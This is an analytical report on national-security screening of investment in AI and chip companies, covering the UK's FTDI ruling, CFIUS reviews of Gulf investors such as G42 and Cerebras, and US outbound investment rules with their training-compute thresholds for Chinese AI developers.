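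The only deal the government prohibited in 2025-26 also involved technology rather than a takeover. Versarien, a British company that works with graphene, an ultra-thin carbon material, planned a joint venture with Anhui Boundary Innovative Materials Technology of China. The venture would have acquired some of Versarien's physical assets and know-how, and the government objected to the transfer of sensitive technology with military uses.

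In June 2026 ministers prohibited Shenzhen HYT, a Chinese telecommunications company with some state ownership, from buying TTG, which supplies communications to the British government, emergency services and operators of critical infrastructure. The government's concerns included access to the sensitive data TTG held. BCLP counts this as only the eighth prohibition since the law took effect.

### FTDI and the courts

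Future Technology Devices International (FTDI), founded in Glasgow in 1992, designs chips that connect equipment through USB ports. On December 7, 2021, four weeks before the Act took effect, a holding company owned by five Chinese funds bought 80.2 percent of FTDI. JAC Capital, a Chinese state-backed private equity firm, managed the funds. The buyer had no duty to notify the government of the deal, but the call-in power applied to it retroactively.

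In 2022 British officials investigated a different Chinese company that seemed to be buying FTDI. A case worker in the Investment Security Unit looked up FTDI in the public company register, which showed that the holding company had taken control in December 2021. She recorded the ownership but did not realize its importance, because she was looking for the other buyer. When that sale fell through, the unit closed the case.

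The unit's director became aware of the 2021 purchase on May 23, 2023. The government called it in on November 22, the last day of the six-month limit. In November 2024, Pat McFadden, then the responsible minister, ordered the holding company to sell its entire stake.

Officials had identified two risks: that FTDI's technology would go to China, and that its owner could disrupt critical infrastructure that used its chips. They recommended a sale only because of the second risk. They concluded that an order to deal with the technology transfer would be neither necessary nor proportionate. FTDI's research and development had been in Singapore for about a decade. The companies replied that they could find no British infrastructure that relied on FTDI's chips, and that the officials had not told them which sites they meant.

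The holding company asked the High Court to cancel the order. It argued that the government had known about the purchase in 2022 and had therefore called it in too late. It also said that the process was unfair, the decision was irrational, and the order gave too few reasons and violated its property rights.

The government answered that the six months began only when the minister personally learned of the deal. Mr Justice Butcher rejected this, because the time limit could otherwise stretch whenever a new minister took office. He held that the Investment Security Unit's knowledge counts, even a fairly junior case worker's, but that other departments' knowledge does not count until they pass it on. He also held that someone in the unit has to know that the acquisition took place and that it may need investigation, so seeing a record of the purchase is not enough.

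The court dismissed the claim in July 2025. Under its reading of "aware", officials can have the relevant facts on file for months before the time limit starts to run. An investor in an AI lab can avoid this uncertainty by notifying the deal voluntarily.

A US court cannot examine the president's reasons for a prohibition, but the High Court agreed to consider whether McFadden's order was irrational or disproportionate. It heard part of the evidence in secret, with security-cleared lawyers representing the holding company's interests in its absence. BCLP concludes that the government still has broad discretion, so the wider right of review may not help investors much in practice.

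On July 1, 2026, the government gave a company called Willow Vision conditional approval to buy the stake. By then the Chinese funds' holding company had owned FTDI for more than four and a half years.

### What the Act could reach at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's most capable models, is based in London and belongs to the American company Alphabet. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, before the November 2020 cutoff, so the minister cannot call in that purchase or attach conditions to it.

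Any buyer of more than 25 percent of DeepMind would almost certainly have to notify the UK government, because DeepMind works on robotics as well as on general models. Under the current rules, Alphabet may even have to notify if it moves DeepMind from one of its subsidiaries to another. The government has promised to exempt some internal reorganizations but had given no details or date by September 2026.

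The minister could also call in a purchase of more than a quarter of Alphabet itself if it created a risk to national security, because the Act covers foreign companies that do business in Britain or supply customers there. The same applies to American labs that have British offices or customers. But the minister normally could not review a stake of a few percent in such a lab, even if the investor had paid billions of dollars for it.

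The asset power covers DeepMind's code and weights when someone acquires a new right to them. If DeepMind licensed a model's weights to a foreign state's technology company, the minister could call in the license and prohibit it. The minister would find it much harder to object if Google moved a copy of the weights from London to California, because Google probably already has the right to use everything DeepMind makes.

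Some of the changes that would matter most to Britain involve no acquisition. Alphabet could move DeepMind's researchers to the United States, close the London office, or stop offering its best model to British users. The US government could also order Alphabet to withhold a model from foreigners, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026. The Act gives the minister no power over these decisions unless an earlier final order covers them.

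A call-in would also depend on technical advice from elsewhere in the government. When the Investment Security Unit left the Cabinet Office in July 2026, the AI Security Institute, the government's main experts on testing advanced models, moved into it. Under the FTDI ruling, the institute's knowledge of a worrying deal would not start the six-month call-in period until the institute told the unit.

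### Allied screening laws

Other allies give ministers similar powers but set different thresholds and describe AI differently. The table shows the rules most relevant to a foreign investor in an AI company.

| Jurisdiction | Does the law name AI? | What stake triggers review? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, for three purposes | Above 25 percent must be notified; material influence or an asset can be called in | One minister |
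| European Union (revised regulation) | Yes | No single figure; national laws set it | The member state |
| Germany | Yes, by harmful use | 20 percent of votes, or less with unusual rights | Economy ministry; the cabinet must approve a prohibition |
| Canada | Yes, in official guidelines | No minimum | Industry minister; the cabinet for a prohibition |
| Japan | Not as a separate sector | 1 percent of a listed company; any shares bought in most unlisted ones | Finance minister and the minister for the industry |
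| Australia | No | Usually 10 percent of a "national security business" | Treasurer |

Germany's 2021 rules apply to investors from outside the EU and its close trading partners. They cover developers of AI that can improve its own algorithms and that someone could use for automated cyberattacks, for imitating people to spread disinformation, or for certain kinds of surveillance. Coverage depends on what the product can do, regardless of what its maker intended. A general-purpose model can do much of this, so the German wording may fit a frontier lab better than the current British wording, which depends on the purpose of the work. Germany can also review a smaller stake if it comes with extra board seats or access to sensitive information that together amount to control.

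Canada can review a foreign investment of any size, including a minority stake, on national security grounds. Its guidelines list AI among the sensitive technologies that officials consider. A 2024 law added a duty to notify the government of some investments before closing, but left the government to choose the sectors by regulation. The duty can apply to minority stakes that bring both access to technical secrets and a board seat or similar rights, which are the closest equivalent to the American covered investment.

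Japan's thresholds look the strictest, but many investors can be exempted from filing if they promise not to take board seats, propose selling important parts of the business, or seek secret technical information. The rights they give up closely match those that bring a small stake under CFIUS's authority. State-owned investors generally cannot use the exemption, although Japan can accredit sovereign wealth funds it trusts. AI developers usually come under the rules because their work falls within the listed software and data-processing industries.

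In Australia, an AI company counts as a national security business only if it meets one of several tests, such as developing critical technology for the armed forces or holding classified information. Foreign government investors face stricter rules and generally need approval to buy a 10 percent stake in any Australian company, regardless of the company's size. The treasurer can also call in some unnotified deals for review up to ten years after they happen, twice the British limit.

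The European Union does not block investments itself. Its first screening regulation, from 2019, set up a system for member states to share information but did not require them to screen anything. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a stricter version. It requires every member state to have a screening law that covers a common list of sensitive fields, including AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. It also covers investments made through foreign-controlled EU companies, so a Gulf or Chinese fund could not avoid the rules by buying through a subsidiary in Luxembourg.

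The new rules have an 18-month transition period, so they cannot apply before mid-2027. The European Commission and other member states can comment on a deal that affects them, but the country where the target company is based makes the final decision. The French economy minister would therefore decide on a deal involving Mistral, the leading French developer of large language models.

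## 2022 to early 2025: Gulf investors in AI firms under US review

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are security partners of the United States, but they also do a great deal of business with China. Between 2022 and early 2025, the main American worry about investors from the two countries was that technology would pass through them to China.

A Gulf investor might learn how an American company designs its chips, or buy the chips for a data center in its own country. A Chinese business partner of that investor could then obtain the designs or use the chips, either with the investor's consent or by spying through equipment the partner had supplied. China would gain technology that US export controls deny it, even though no Chinese company had bought a stake in an American company.

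### Prosperity7 and Rain AI

Rain AI, a Silicon Valley startup, designed brain-inspired chips meant to reduce the movement of data between memory and processor, which uses much of the power in AI computing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was an early investor. In 2022 Rain raised $25 million in a round co-led by Prosperity7, a $1 billion venture fund owned by the state-controlled oil company Saudi Aramco.

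CFIUS later told Prosperity7 to undo the investment, according to Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). The fund sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm. The data company PitchBook recorded the sale, but only unnamed sources described CFIUS's role. CFIUS would not discuss the case, and Rain, Altman and both funds did not reply to Bloomberg.

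The size of Prosperity7's stake and the rights that came with it are not public. No president announced a prohibition, so Prosperity7 presumably agreed to sell before the case reached the White House.

The concern was apparently Saudi Arabia's ties with China. Aramco had invested billions of dollars in China's energy sector, and the kingdom was trying to attract Chinese technology companies. A review is most useful before an investor has seen a finished design, so the early stage of Rain's technology does not make the case minor.

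### FTX's Anthropic shares

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought about 8 percent of Anthropic for $500 million in 2021 and went bankrupt the following year. In March 2024 it agreed to sell most of the stake to about two dozen institutional investors for $884 million, to help repay its customers.

The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which agreed to pay $500 million for 16,664,167 shares, or $30 each. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, fully controls ATIC, according to Binance's *FTX's $884M Anthropic Shares Sale to Boost Underlying Token Value* (2024), which summarizes a CoinDesk report. The trading firm Jane Street and funds managed by Fidelity were also buyers, according to court documents described in Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. FTX's whole stake was worth more than $1 billion at the time, so ATIC's part was probably less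 than 4 percent of Anthropic.

FTX ruled out selling to Saudi investors, according to The Block, which cites a CNBC report based on anonymous sources. Anthropic reportedly did not want Saudi money either. A company can turn away an investor without showing evidence of a threat, and no court will review its reasons. If the seller is bankrupt, though, excluding a rich bidder may lower the price and leave less money for creditors.

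The US government announced no review of ATIC's purchase. The sale needed approval from John Dorsey, the Delaware bankruptcy judge, according to BTW Media's *FTX to sell majority of stake in Anthropic for US$884 million*. A bankruptcy judge's task, however, is to protect creditors rather than national security. CFIUS had no authority over such a small stake if the shares brought no special rights. ATIC was spending 20 times as much as all the investors in Rain's 2022 round combined.

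Chinese ties alone don't easily explain why Abu Dhabi's money was acceptable and Saudi Arabia's was not. Mubadala was also an investor in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that members of Congress were then criticizing for its links to China.

### Microsoft's investment in G42

G42 runs data centers and develops AI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 for a trade blacklist. According to OODA Loop, he alleged that the company had ties to blacklisted Chinese firms, including the telecommunications equipment maker Huawei.

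Three months later Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. CFIUS could not review this deal, because an American company was buying into a foreign one. Even so, US and Emirati officials took part in the year-long negotiations, according to DIGITIMES.

The US government could bargain over G42's conduct even without power over the investment itself, because it could restrict G42's access to American technology. Since October 2023, companies had needed a license to export advanced AI chips to the UAE, and blacklisting G42 would have restricted its access further.

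The New York Times reported that the Biden administration had largely orchestrated Microsoft's investment in G42 to keep China out. CRN's *Microsoft To Invest $1.5B In UAE AI Developer G42* says that, according to the newspaper, G42 would stop using Huawei equipment, let Microsoft audit its use of technology, and ask permission before sharing technology with others. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft thus obtained the kind of access that CFIUS tries to deny to foreign investors in sensitive American companies.

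In return, G42 would get to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft would use G42's data centers to reach customers in Africa and Central Asia. The two companies also planned a $1 billion fund to support AI developers.

The text of the security terms is not public, and it is unclear who can enforce them. Microsoft (2024) describes an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" between itself and G42, which the companies wrote in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Reuters instead reported that G42 signed a national security agreement with the United States (CP24, *Cerebras IPO further delayed as U.S. national security review drags on*, 2025). If only the two companies signed, the US government would have to rely on Microsoft to enforce the contract, or use its own power over exports.

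The purpose of the deal is better documented than its terms. Fast Company Middle East reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House official, discussed it in June 2024 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) sums up the administration's reason as getting Huawei out of the way.

### G42's stake in Cerebras

G42 accounted for 87 percent of the revenue of Cerebras, a California AI chip company, in the first half of 2024. It also committed to buy $335 million of Cerebras stock by April 2025, which would have given it more than 5 percent of the company. Cerebras's 2024 draft prospectus also mentions an option for G42 to obtain more shares.

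Cerebras and G42 notified CFIUS of G42's purchase of Cerebras shares. They then changed the agreement to give G42 only non-voting shares, which they argued were outside CFIUS's authority. In September 2024, they asked to withdraw their filing, and Cerebras published its plans for a stock market listing.

CFIUS can still review a minority stake without voting rights if the stake carries certain other rights, such as an observer seat, according to Mayer Brown's *Navigating Complexities for Tech General Counsels* (2024). The companies' argument therefore depended on whether G42 would receive any of those rights with its shares. If so, the parties probably had to file with CFIUS, because Cerebras needed a license to export its systems to the UAE.

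#### The delay

In October 2024, XM's *Cerebras likely to postpone IPO due to CFIUS review delay* cited a Reuters report that the listing would probably be delayed. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras may postpone IPO as US government investigates potential AI tech transfer* linked the review to fears that G42 could help technology reach China. The case was still open in late March 2025, six months after the companies tried to withdraw from the review and well past the usual maximum of 120 days.

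Unnamed sources told Reuters that the purchase had seemed close to approval in late 2024. After the administration changed, important posts stayed empty, including that of the Treasury official who oversees CFIUS. Several CFIUS lawyers said G42's past ties to Huawei made approval politically risky. National security lawyers added that staff might be reluctant to take that risk while the new administration was dismissing thousands of federal workers. Jim Secreto, a former Treasury and Commerce official, gave a more routine explanation: staff want to brief new political leaders before proceeding with a prominent case.

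On March 31, 2025, Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the sale of shares to G42. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, publicly thanked President Trump and the leaders of the UAE, according to NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO*. CFIUS did not comment. In Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025), the company said it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee. That could mean that CFIUS approved the purchase, which would have given the deal safe harbor, or that it accepted the argument about non-voting shares and allowed the filing to be withdrawn, which would not.

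#### What G42 received

G42 never completed the $335 million purchase, which would have given it about 22.9 million shares at $14.66 each. In August 2025 the parties revised the share purchase agreement to cover only 5.8 million shares, all of which other investors had bought the year before. These figures come from Cerebras's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). By December, G42 was no longer on the list of Cerebras's investors, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025).

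G42 soon returned as a smaller shareholder. In December 2025 and April 2026, Cerebras gave it warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) for a total of 3.5 million non-voting shares at one cent each. Companies sometimes give large customers such warrants as a discount. G42 used them all, paying about $35,000 for shares worth roughly $545 million at the midpoint of the price range Cerebras set for its listing. The shares made up about 1.6 percent of the company, whereas G42 had originally sought more than 5 percent.

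G42 could convert these shares into ordinary voting shares, but it would gain little voting power. Cerebras's existing shareholders hold a class of shares with 20 votes each, and that class would have about 99 percent of the votes after the listing.

#### The effect on the listing

Cerebras went public in May 2026, and its shares rose almost 70 percent on the first day. The CFIUS review explains only part of the roughly 20 months between its first published plans and the listing. Six months after CFIUS finished, Cerebras raised $1.1 billion privately, and days later it withdrew its first application to list, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025) reports. It applied again in April 2026.

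Waiting did not obviously hurt Cerebras. It lost $481.6 million in 2024 and reported a profit of $237.8 million in 2025, though it would have made a loss again without an accounting gain. While waiting, it also won a contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion. According to Fortune's *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO* (2026), the worries of 2024, including the tie to G42, seemed far behind the company.

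### The evidence that technology could reach China

Gulf investors' links to China are well established. G42 had close ties with Huawei, investments in Chinese companies, and Chinese hardware suppliers that it promised to drop. The evidence about Prosperity7 is thinner, because Aramco's energy projects in China show a business relationship but not how a chip design would reach China.

None of the four cases has produced public proof that an investor passed American technology to China. This is only weak evidence that none did, since the intelligence reports CFIUS uses are classified and a copied design may leave no trace. The law also does not require proof of a past leak, so CFIUS could treat a company that depends on Chinese suppliers as a threat even if it has done nothing wrong.

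The US government seems to have considered the risk from G42 manageable, since it supported Microsoft's investment and licensed Cerebras to export several generations of its systems to G42. Officials would probably not have done either if they had firm evidence that G42 was handing technology to China. But they may have believed that G42 would turn to Chinese suppliers if American ones refused to deal with it.

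In the Cerebras case, the concern about China had more to do with the computers than with G42's stake in the company. G42 was already a customer, and a Chinese user could misuse a computer in Abu Dhabi whether or not G42 owned part of Cerebras. The export licenses address that danger directly by requiring both Cerebras and its customer to take strict measures against diversion. A stake would have added risk only if it gave G42 something a customer would not get, such as plans for future chips. The shares were non-voting and carried no special rights, so they added little risk.

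### How Gulf investors responded

G42 answered the criticism mainly by promising to change its suppliers. AP's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in AI firm G42* notes that, before the Microsoft deal, G42 had already said it would cut ties to Chinese hardware companies. G42 also reduced its investments in China, which Gallagher said he was "glad" to see. When Reuters asked about the Cerebras review in 2025, G42 declined to discuss CFIUS but said its progress in the United States and Europe reflected growing confidence in the company.

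In the Gulf business press, EnterpriseAM's *Rising protectionism in the West scuppers Saudi chip investment* called the forced sale of Prosperity7's stake in Rain AI a new kind of protectionism, in which Western countries block Arab capital from industries they consider strategic. This is hard to refute because the process was secret and Prosperity7 had no published reason to contest. But a general policy against Arab money would not fit the other cases. An Abu Dhabi state company could buy $500 million of Anthropic shares, and the US government helped bring Microsoft and G42 together.

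Investors could fairly complain that the standard was unclear. Saudi and Emirati investors both had Chinese partners but were treated differently, and much of the difference came from private companies' choices and confidential talks. An investor could not tell in advance how much of its Chinese business it would have to give up.

### Bargaining over the investor's other partners

An unfinished review can change a deal, as it did when G42 gave up its votes in Cerebras before CFIUS had reached any decision. The government had little to lose by waiting, but Cerebras was trying to sell shares to the public, and buyers wanted to know whether its biggest customer would also be a major shareholder. Since G42 could wait, Cerebras had more reason than G42 to accept weaker terms for the investor if that might end the review.

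There is no good evidence that officials used delay as a tactic. Reuters' sources attributed the delay to vacancies and caution, and the companies had switched to non-voting shares before the worst of it. But a company trying to complete a listing is under the same pressure whatever the cause of the delay. The frontier labs may face similar pressure when they need money for a data center by a certain date.

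American demands also covered G42's own operations, not just the company receiving its money. Most mitigation agreements make the American business less vulnerable. An investor that removes Huawei equipment from its own operations instead reduces the threat it poses, which benefits every American company that later works with it. G42's promises to Microsoft could therefore also make its purchase of Cerebras shares less worrying, although Cerebras was not part of that deal.

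Such promises are difficult to check. American officials cannot inspect a data center in Abu Dhabi as easily as one in California, and the reported terms give Microsoft the right to audit G42. Microsoft has the technical skill to do this well, but it has also invested $1.5 billion in G42 and has a commercial reason to keep working with the company, so it may be slow to report a violation that could end the partnership.

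The reviews also did little to reduce Cerebras's dependence on Abu Dhabi. G42 supplied 85 percent of the company's revenue in 2024. In 2025 G42's share fell to 24 percent, but the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a related Abu Dhabi institution, supplied another 62 percent. Customers that large can influence what a company builds without owning any of it. CFIUS has no authority over ordinary sales, but the Commerce Department can revoke the export licenses if Cerebras or its customers break the security conditions.

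## From 2023: US limits on investing in foreign AI companies

CFIUS reviews foreign investment in American companies. Until January 2025, the United States had no comparable program for American investment abroad, and a California venture capital firm could finance an AI company in Beijing unless sanctions or another law forbade it. Some members of Congress had wanted to change this since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. The outbound investment rules now ban some of these investments and require Americans to report others.

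### What an investor brings besides money

Export controls can stop an American company from sending chips or software to China, but they don't stop an American investor from introducing a Chinese founder to engineers, customers and other investors. The US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies* (2024) calls such help "intangible benefits," including prestige, management advice, contacts with investors and skilled staff, entry to new markets, and easier access to further finance.

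The case for the rules depends heavily on these benefits. China has plenty of its own capital, so a ban that removed only American money might achieve little. A well-known American investor is harder to replace, though the effect of its name and contacts is difficult to measure. The Treasury also argues that the Chinese government can compel private companies to share technology with its army and intelligence services, so investing in a commercial AI lab could create a military risk.

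President Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on August 9, 2023, declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The order covered US investment in three fields (chips, quantum technology and AI) in one "country of concern," China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It left the details to the Treasury, which issued its final rule on October 28, 2024, after two rounds of public comment. The rule took effect on January 2, 2025.

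### Who must comply, and for which deals

The rule applies to US persons, meaning American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organized under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. An American partner at a Singapore fund is therefore a US person, and so is a French investor while she works in New York.

AGORA's *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)*, a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, lists six kinds of covered deal:

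- buying shares in a covered company, or an instrument that can turn into shares
- lending it money in return for a share of profits, a right to appoint directors, or similar rights
- converting an earlier instrument into shares
- building or buying operations in China that will do the sensitive work
- forming a joint venture with a Chinese partner to do such work, wherever the venture is based
- joining a foreign investment fund as a limited partner, if the investor knows that the fund will probably invest in Chinese companies in the three fields and the fund then makes an investment that the rule would cover if an American made it

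A company outside China can also be covered. It counts as Chinese if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. It is also covered if it has a stake in Chinese companies that do the sensitive work and those companies account for more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses. A holding company in the Cayman Islands would meet this second test if 60 percent of its operating expenses came from an AI lab it owned in Beijing.

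Americans cannot avoid the rule by acting through foreigners. A US company must take all reasonable steps to stop a foreign company it controls from making a prohibited investment, and an American executive at a foreign firm may not knowingly direct one.

Liability depends on what the investor knew, or could have learned through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry." Officials consider whether the investor questioned the company, sought written assurances from it, and searched public records and commercial databases. They also consider whether the investor ignored warning signs, such as evasive answers, or deliberately avoided learning the facts. An investor who was deceived after careful checks has a good defense.

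### Reporting, penalties and exceptions

Investors decide for themselves whether a deal is prohibited, notifiable or outside the rule. They do not wait for the government's approval, whereas with CFIUS they often do. They must report a notifiable deal within 30 days after it closes, by which time the Chinese company may already have the money. The Treasury can exempt a deal it considers in the national interest.

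The maximum civil fine for a violation is twice the value of the deal or a fixed sum ($377,700 in 2025), whichever is greater. An investor who makes a prohibited $50 million investment could therefore be fined up to $100 million. The Treasury can also order the investor to sell the stake, and willful violators face criminal prosecution.

Americans can still buy publicly traded shares in Chinese AI companies, such as Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. This exception fits the rule's rationale, because buying shares on the stock market gives Alibaba's engineers no advice or introductions. Other exceptions cover some limited partners, transfers within a corporate group, investments promised before the order, and complete buyouts of Chinese owners. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Outbound Investment Regulations*, an investment loses its exception if the investor gets a board or observer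 seat, a right to nominate directors, or a role in substantive business decisions. Similar rights let CFIUS review a small stake in an American company.

### The current tests for AI

According to the law firm Pillsbury, how the rule treats an AI developer depends on the intended use of its system and the computing power used to train it.

Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops AI exclusively or intentionally for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance purposes, or one that develops a system trained with more than 10^25 operations. The limit is 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA, because of the fear that such a model could help someone design a pathogen.

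US investors may fund a foreign company developing a less powerful system, but must report the deal if training took more than 10^23 operations. Regardless of how much computing power the system used, they must also report the deal if the company intends the system for cybersecurity, digital forensics, testing computer defenses, or controlling robots.

A training run takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text or other data) the model processes. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust that parameter.

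DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That model would have made an American investment in DeepSeek notifiable but not prohibited, unless the company intended one of the banned uses. An investor who wrongly counted all 671 billion parameters would have calculated about 6 × 10^25 operations and concluded that the deal was prohibited.

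The table adds two American models, to show how the rule would treat a Chinese company that trained the same thing.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Result for a Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Notice |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Ban |
| Evo 2 (Arc Institute, trained on DNA) | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | Ban |

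Evo 2 took less computing power than DeepSeek-V3 but falls under the ban because of its biological data.

These results show how poorly the thresholds track capability. DeepSeek's V3 used only a third of the computing power that triggers the ban, but DeepSeek soon built its R1 model on it, and R1 set off a sharp fall in American technology shares in January 2025. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B is small enough to run on a good laptop, yet its training took about 8 × 10^23 operations, eight times the level that requires a report.

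Investors also have trouble applying the test. A start-up may not disclose its figures, and the formula leaves out extra training that a company does after the main run. The rule also depends on what investors know when they buy, so they could probably buy into a lab whose largest model took 10^24 operations, and the lab could then spend their money on a run ten times larger. They would, however, have to stay out of the next funding round.

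### The 2025 Act and the Treasury's proposal

The rule depended on an emergency declaration that the president had to renew every year. On December 18, 2025, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) gave the program a permanent basis in the Defense Production Act, which also contains the CFIUS law.

The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros" to the countries of concern. It adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems (vehicles and weapons that travel at more than five times the speed of sound) to the covered technologies, and lets the Treasury add more. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* notes that Congress left the technical limits to the Treasury. According to Dechert, the Act also creates a process, similar to CFIUS's, for finding deals that investors failed to report.

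The Treasury published its proposal on October 22, 2026. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, or roughly five a month. That number does not measure how many investments the rule deterred or how many investors broke it undetected.

The biggest change for AI is the loss of the middle category, which let Americans invest in a Chinese AI developer and report the deal afterwards. The proposal would prohibit investment in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system," according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The term means AI in general, not just machines smarter than people. President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" in an executive order of September 29, according to Stan's *Outbound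 investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (2026).

| | Rule in force since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| Technologies | Chips and supercomputers, quantum technology, AI | Adds hypersonic systems and biotechnology, and covers more chips and data center hardware |
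| AI | Ban or notice, depending on use and computing power | Ban on investing in developers of any AI system |
| Companies based outside China | Covered if at least half Chinese-owned, or if more than half of their finances depend on covered Chinese companies | Also covered if a Chinese person can direct their management, or if their main business activities are in China |
| Blacklisted companies | Notifiable deals become prohibited if the company is on certain lists, such as Commerce's trade blacklist | Adds the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and a planned list of biotechnology companies |
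| American executives abroad | Must not direct prohibited deals | Must also report notifiable deals that they direct |
| Exceptions | Listed shares and several others, with no general minimum value | Still leaves out listed shares, and applies only above $50,000 |

The additional countries will probably matter less than the new treatment of AI. Steptoe expects adding them to have a limited effect because sanctions already restrict business with them, and Stan reports that Venezuela does not currently meet the proposal's definition. Russia could become an exception. Trump waived sanctions on Russia days before the proposal, after a deal over diesel fuel (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

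The public can comment on the proposal until December 7, 2026, and the Treasury must issue a final rule by March 13, 2027. The law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) points out that the changes would not be retroactive. Until they take effect, Americans can invest in less powerful Chinese AI systems if they report the investment.

### Arguments over a flat ban

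The research firm Rhodium Group considers the proposal's bans unusually broad for the Trump administration, which had mostly taken a hands-off approach to technology controls. In the firm's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), Goujon and Bouchaud say the proposal confirms their expectation that technological competition with China will limit the president's willingness to bargain with Beijing. They say the Treasury dropped the computing thresholds because AI advances too fast for any single number to identify the advanced models, and DeepSeek-V3 supports that explanation.

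A flat ban treats a company that makes warehouse robots like one that trains frontier models. Rhodium Group lists agent software, industrial and humanoid robots, self-driving vehicles and drones among the products covered. The current definition of an AI system is nearly as broad, since it includes any software or hardware that runs partly on a model. Until now, the tests for use and computing power have kept most ordinary products out of the ban. In March 2026, by contrast, British ministers agreed to remove routine uses of AI from their screening law.

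Some investors and companies object to the cost and uncertainty. Several who commented on the 2024 rule asked for clearer definitions or for requirements no heavier than necessary, and others warned about American competitiveness. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, told Wiseman and Tang that companies will need "more substantial compliance programs" under the new proposal. MichBio, a trade association for Michigan's biotechnology companies, says in *Treasury Coins Act Proposal Brings Biotech into Outbound Investment Restrictions* that the proposal raises questions about international partnerships and financing.

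Checking a company's links to China will also become harder. The Act's definition of a covered foreign person includes members of the Chinese Communist Party, according to Mondaq's *US Law Will Widen Constraints on Outbound Investments*. The party has about 100 million members, and a California venture firm has no reliable way to find out whether a founder is one of them.

A more basic objection is that foreign competitors remain free to invest. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury itself worries about this in biotechnology, where European drug companies could buy Chinese discoveries that American companies could not. Foreign firms might also avoid hiring Americans, whose personal duties under the rule could complicate a deal. Rhodium Group expects the US government to respond by pressing its trading partners to adopt similar controls.

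Supporters answer that money can speed up the development of military technology as much as transferring the technology can. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies made this argument to Wiseman and Tang. The argument is stronger for a start-up that depends on foreign backers than for Alibaba, which can pay for its own research and can still sell listed shares to Americans.

### Manus: American money, a Singapore address and a Chinese order

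Butterfly Effect was founded in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the web, writes reports and does other tasks for users. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, then led a $75 million investment that valued the company at about $500 million.

By May 9, 2025, the Treasury was examining Benchmark's ties to Manus, according to the news site Semafor. That summer Manus laid off staff in China and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes its incorporation there as a way around the American restrictions. Rhodium Group says the Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move, and the Treasury does not appear to have announced an outcome.

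The rule fit the case poorly even before Manus left China. More than half of the company's expenses might well have come from its Chinese offices, which would have met one test. But a general-purpose agent is not designed for spying, cybersecurity or robots, and a company can build one on other developers' models without a large training run. Neither point would help the investor under the 2026 proposal, which would cover any AI developer whose main activities were in China or whose management a Chinese citizen could direct, even from Singapore.

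The proposal would close this gap, but it would also remove a reason for Chinese founders to move abroad. The American rules gave Manus a reason to leave China, and its move arguably served American interests because its engineers and technology left too. If a founder's Chinese nationality is enough to keep American investors away even after a move, some founders may stay and raise money at home.

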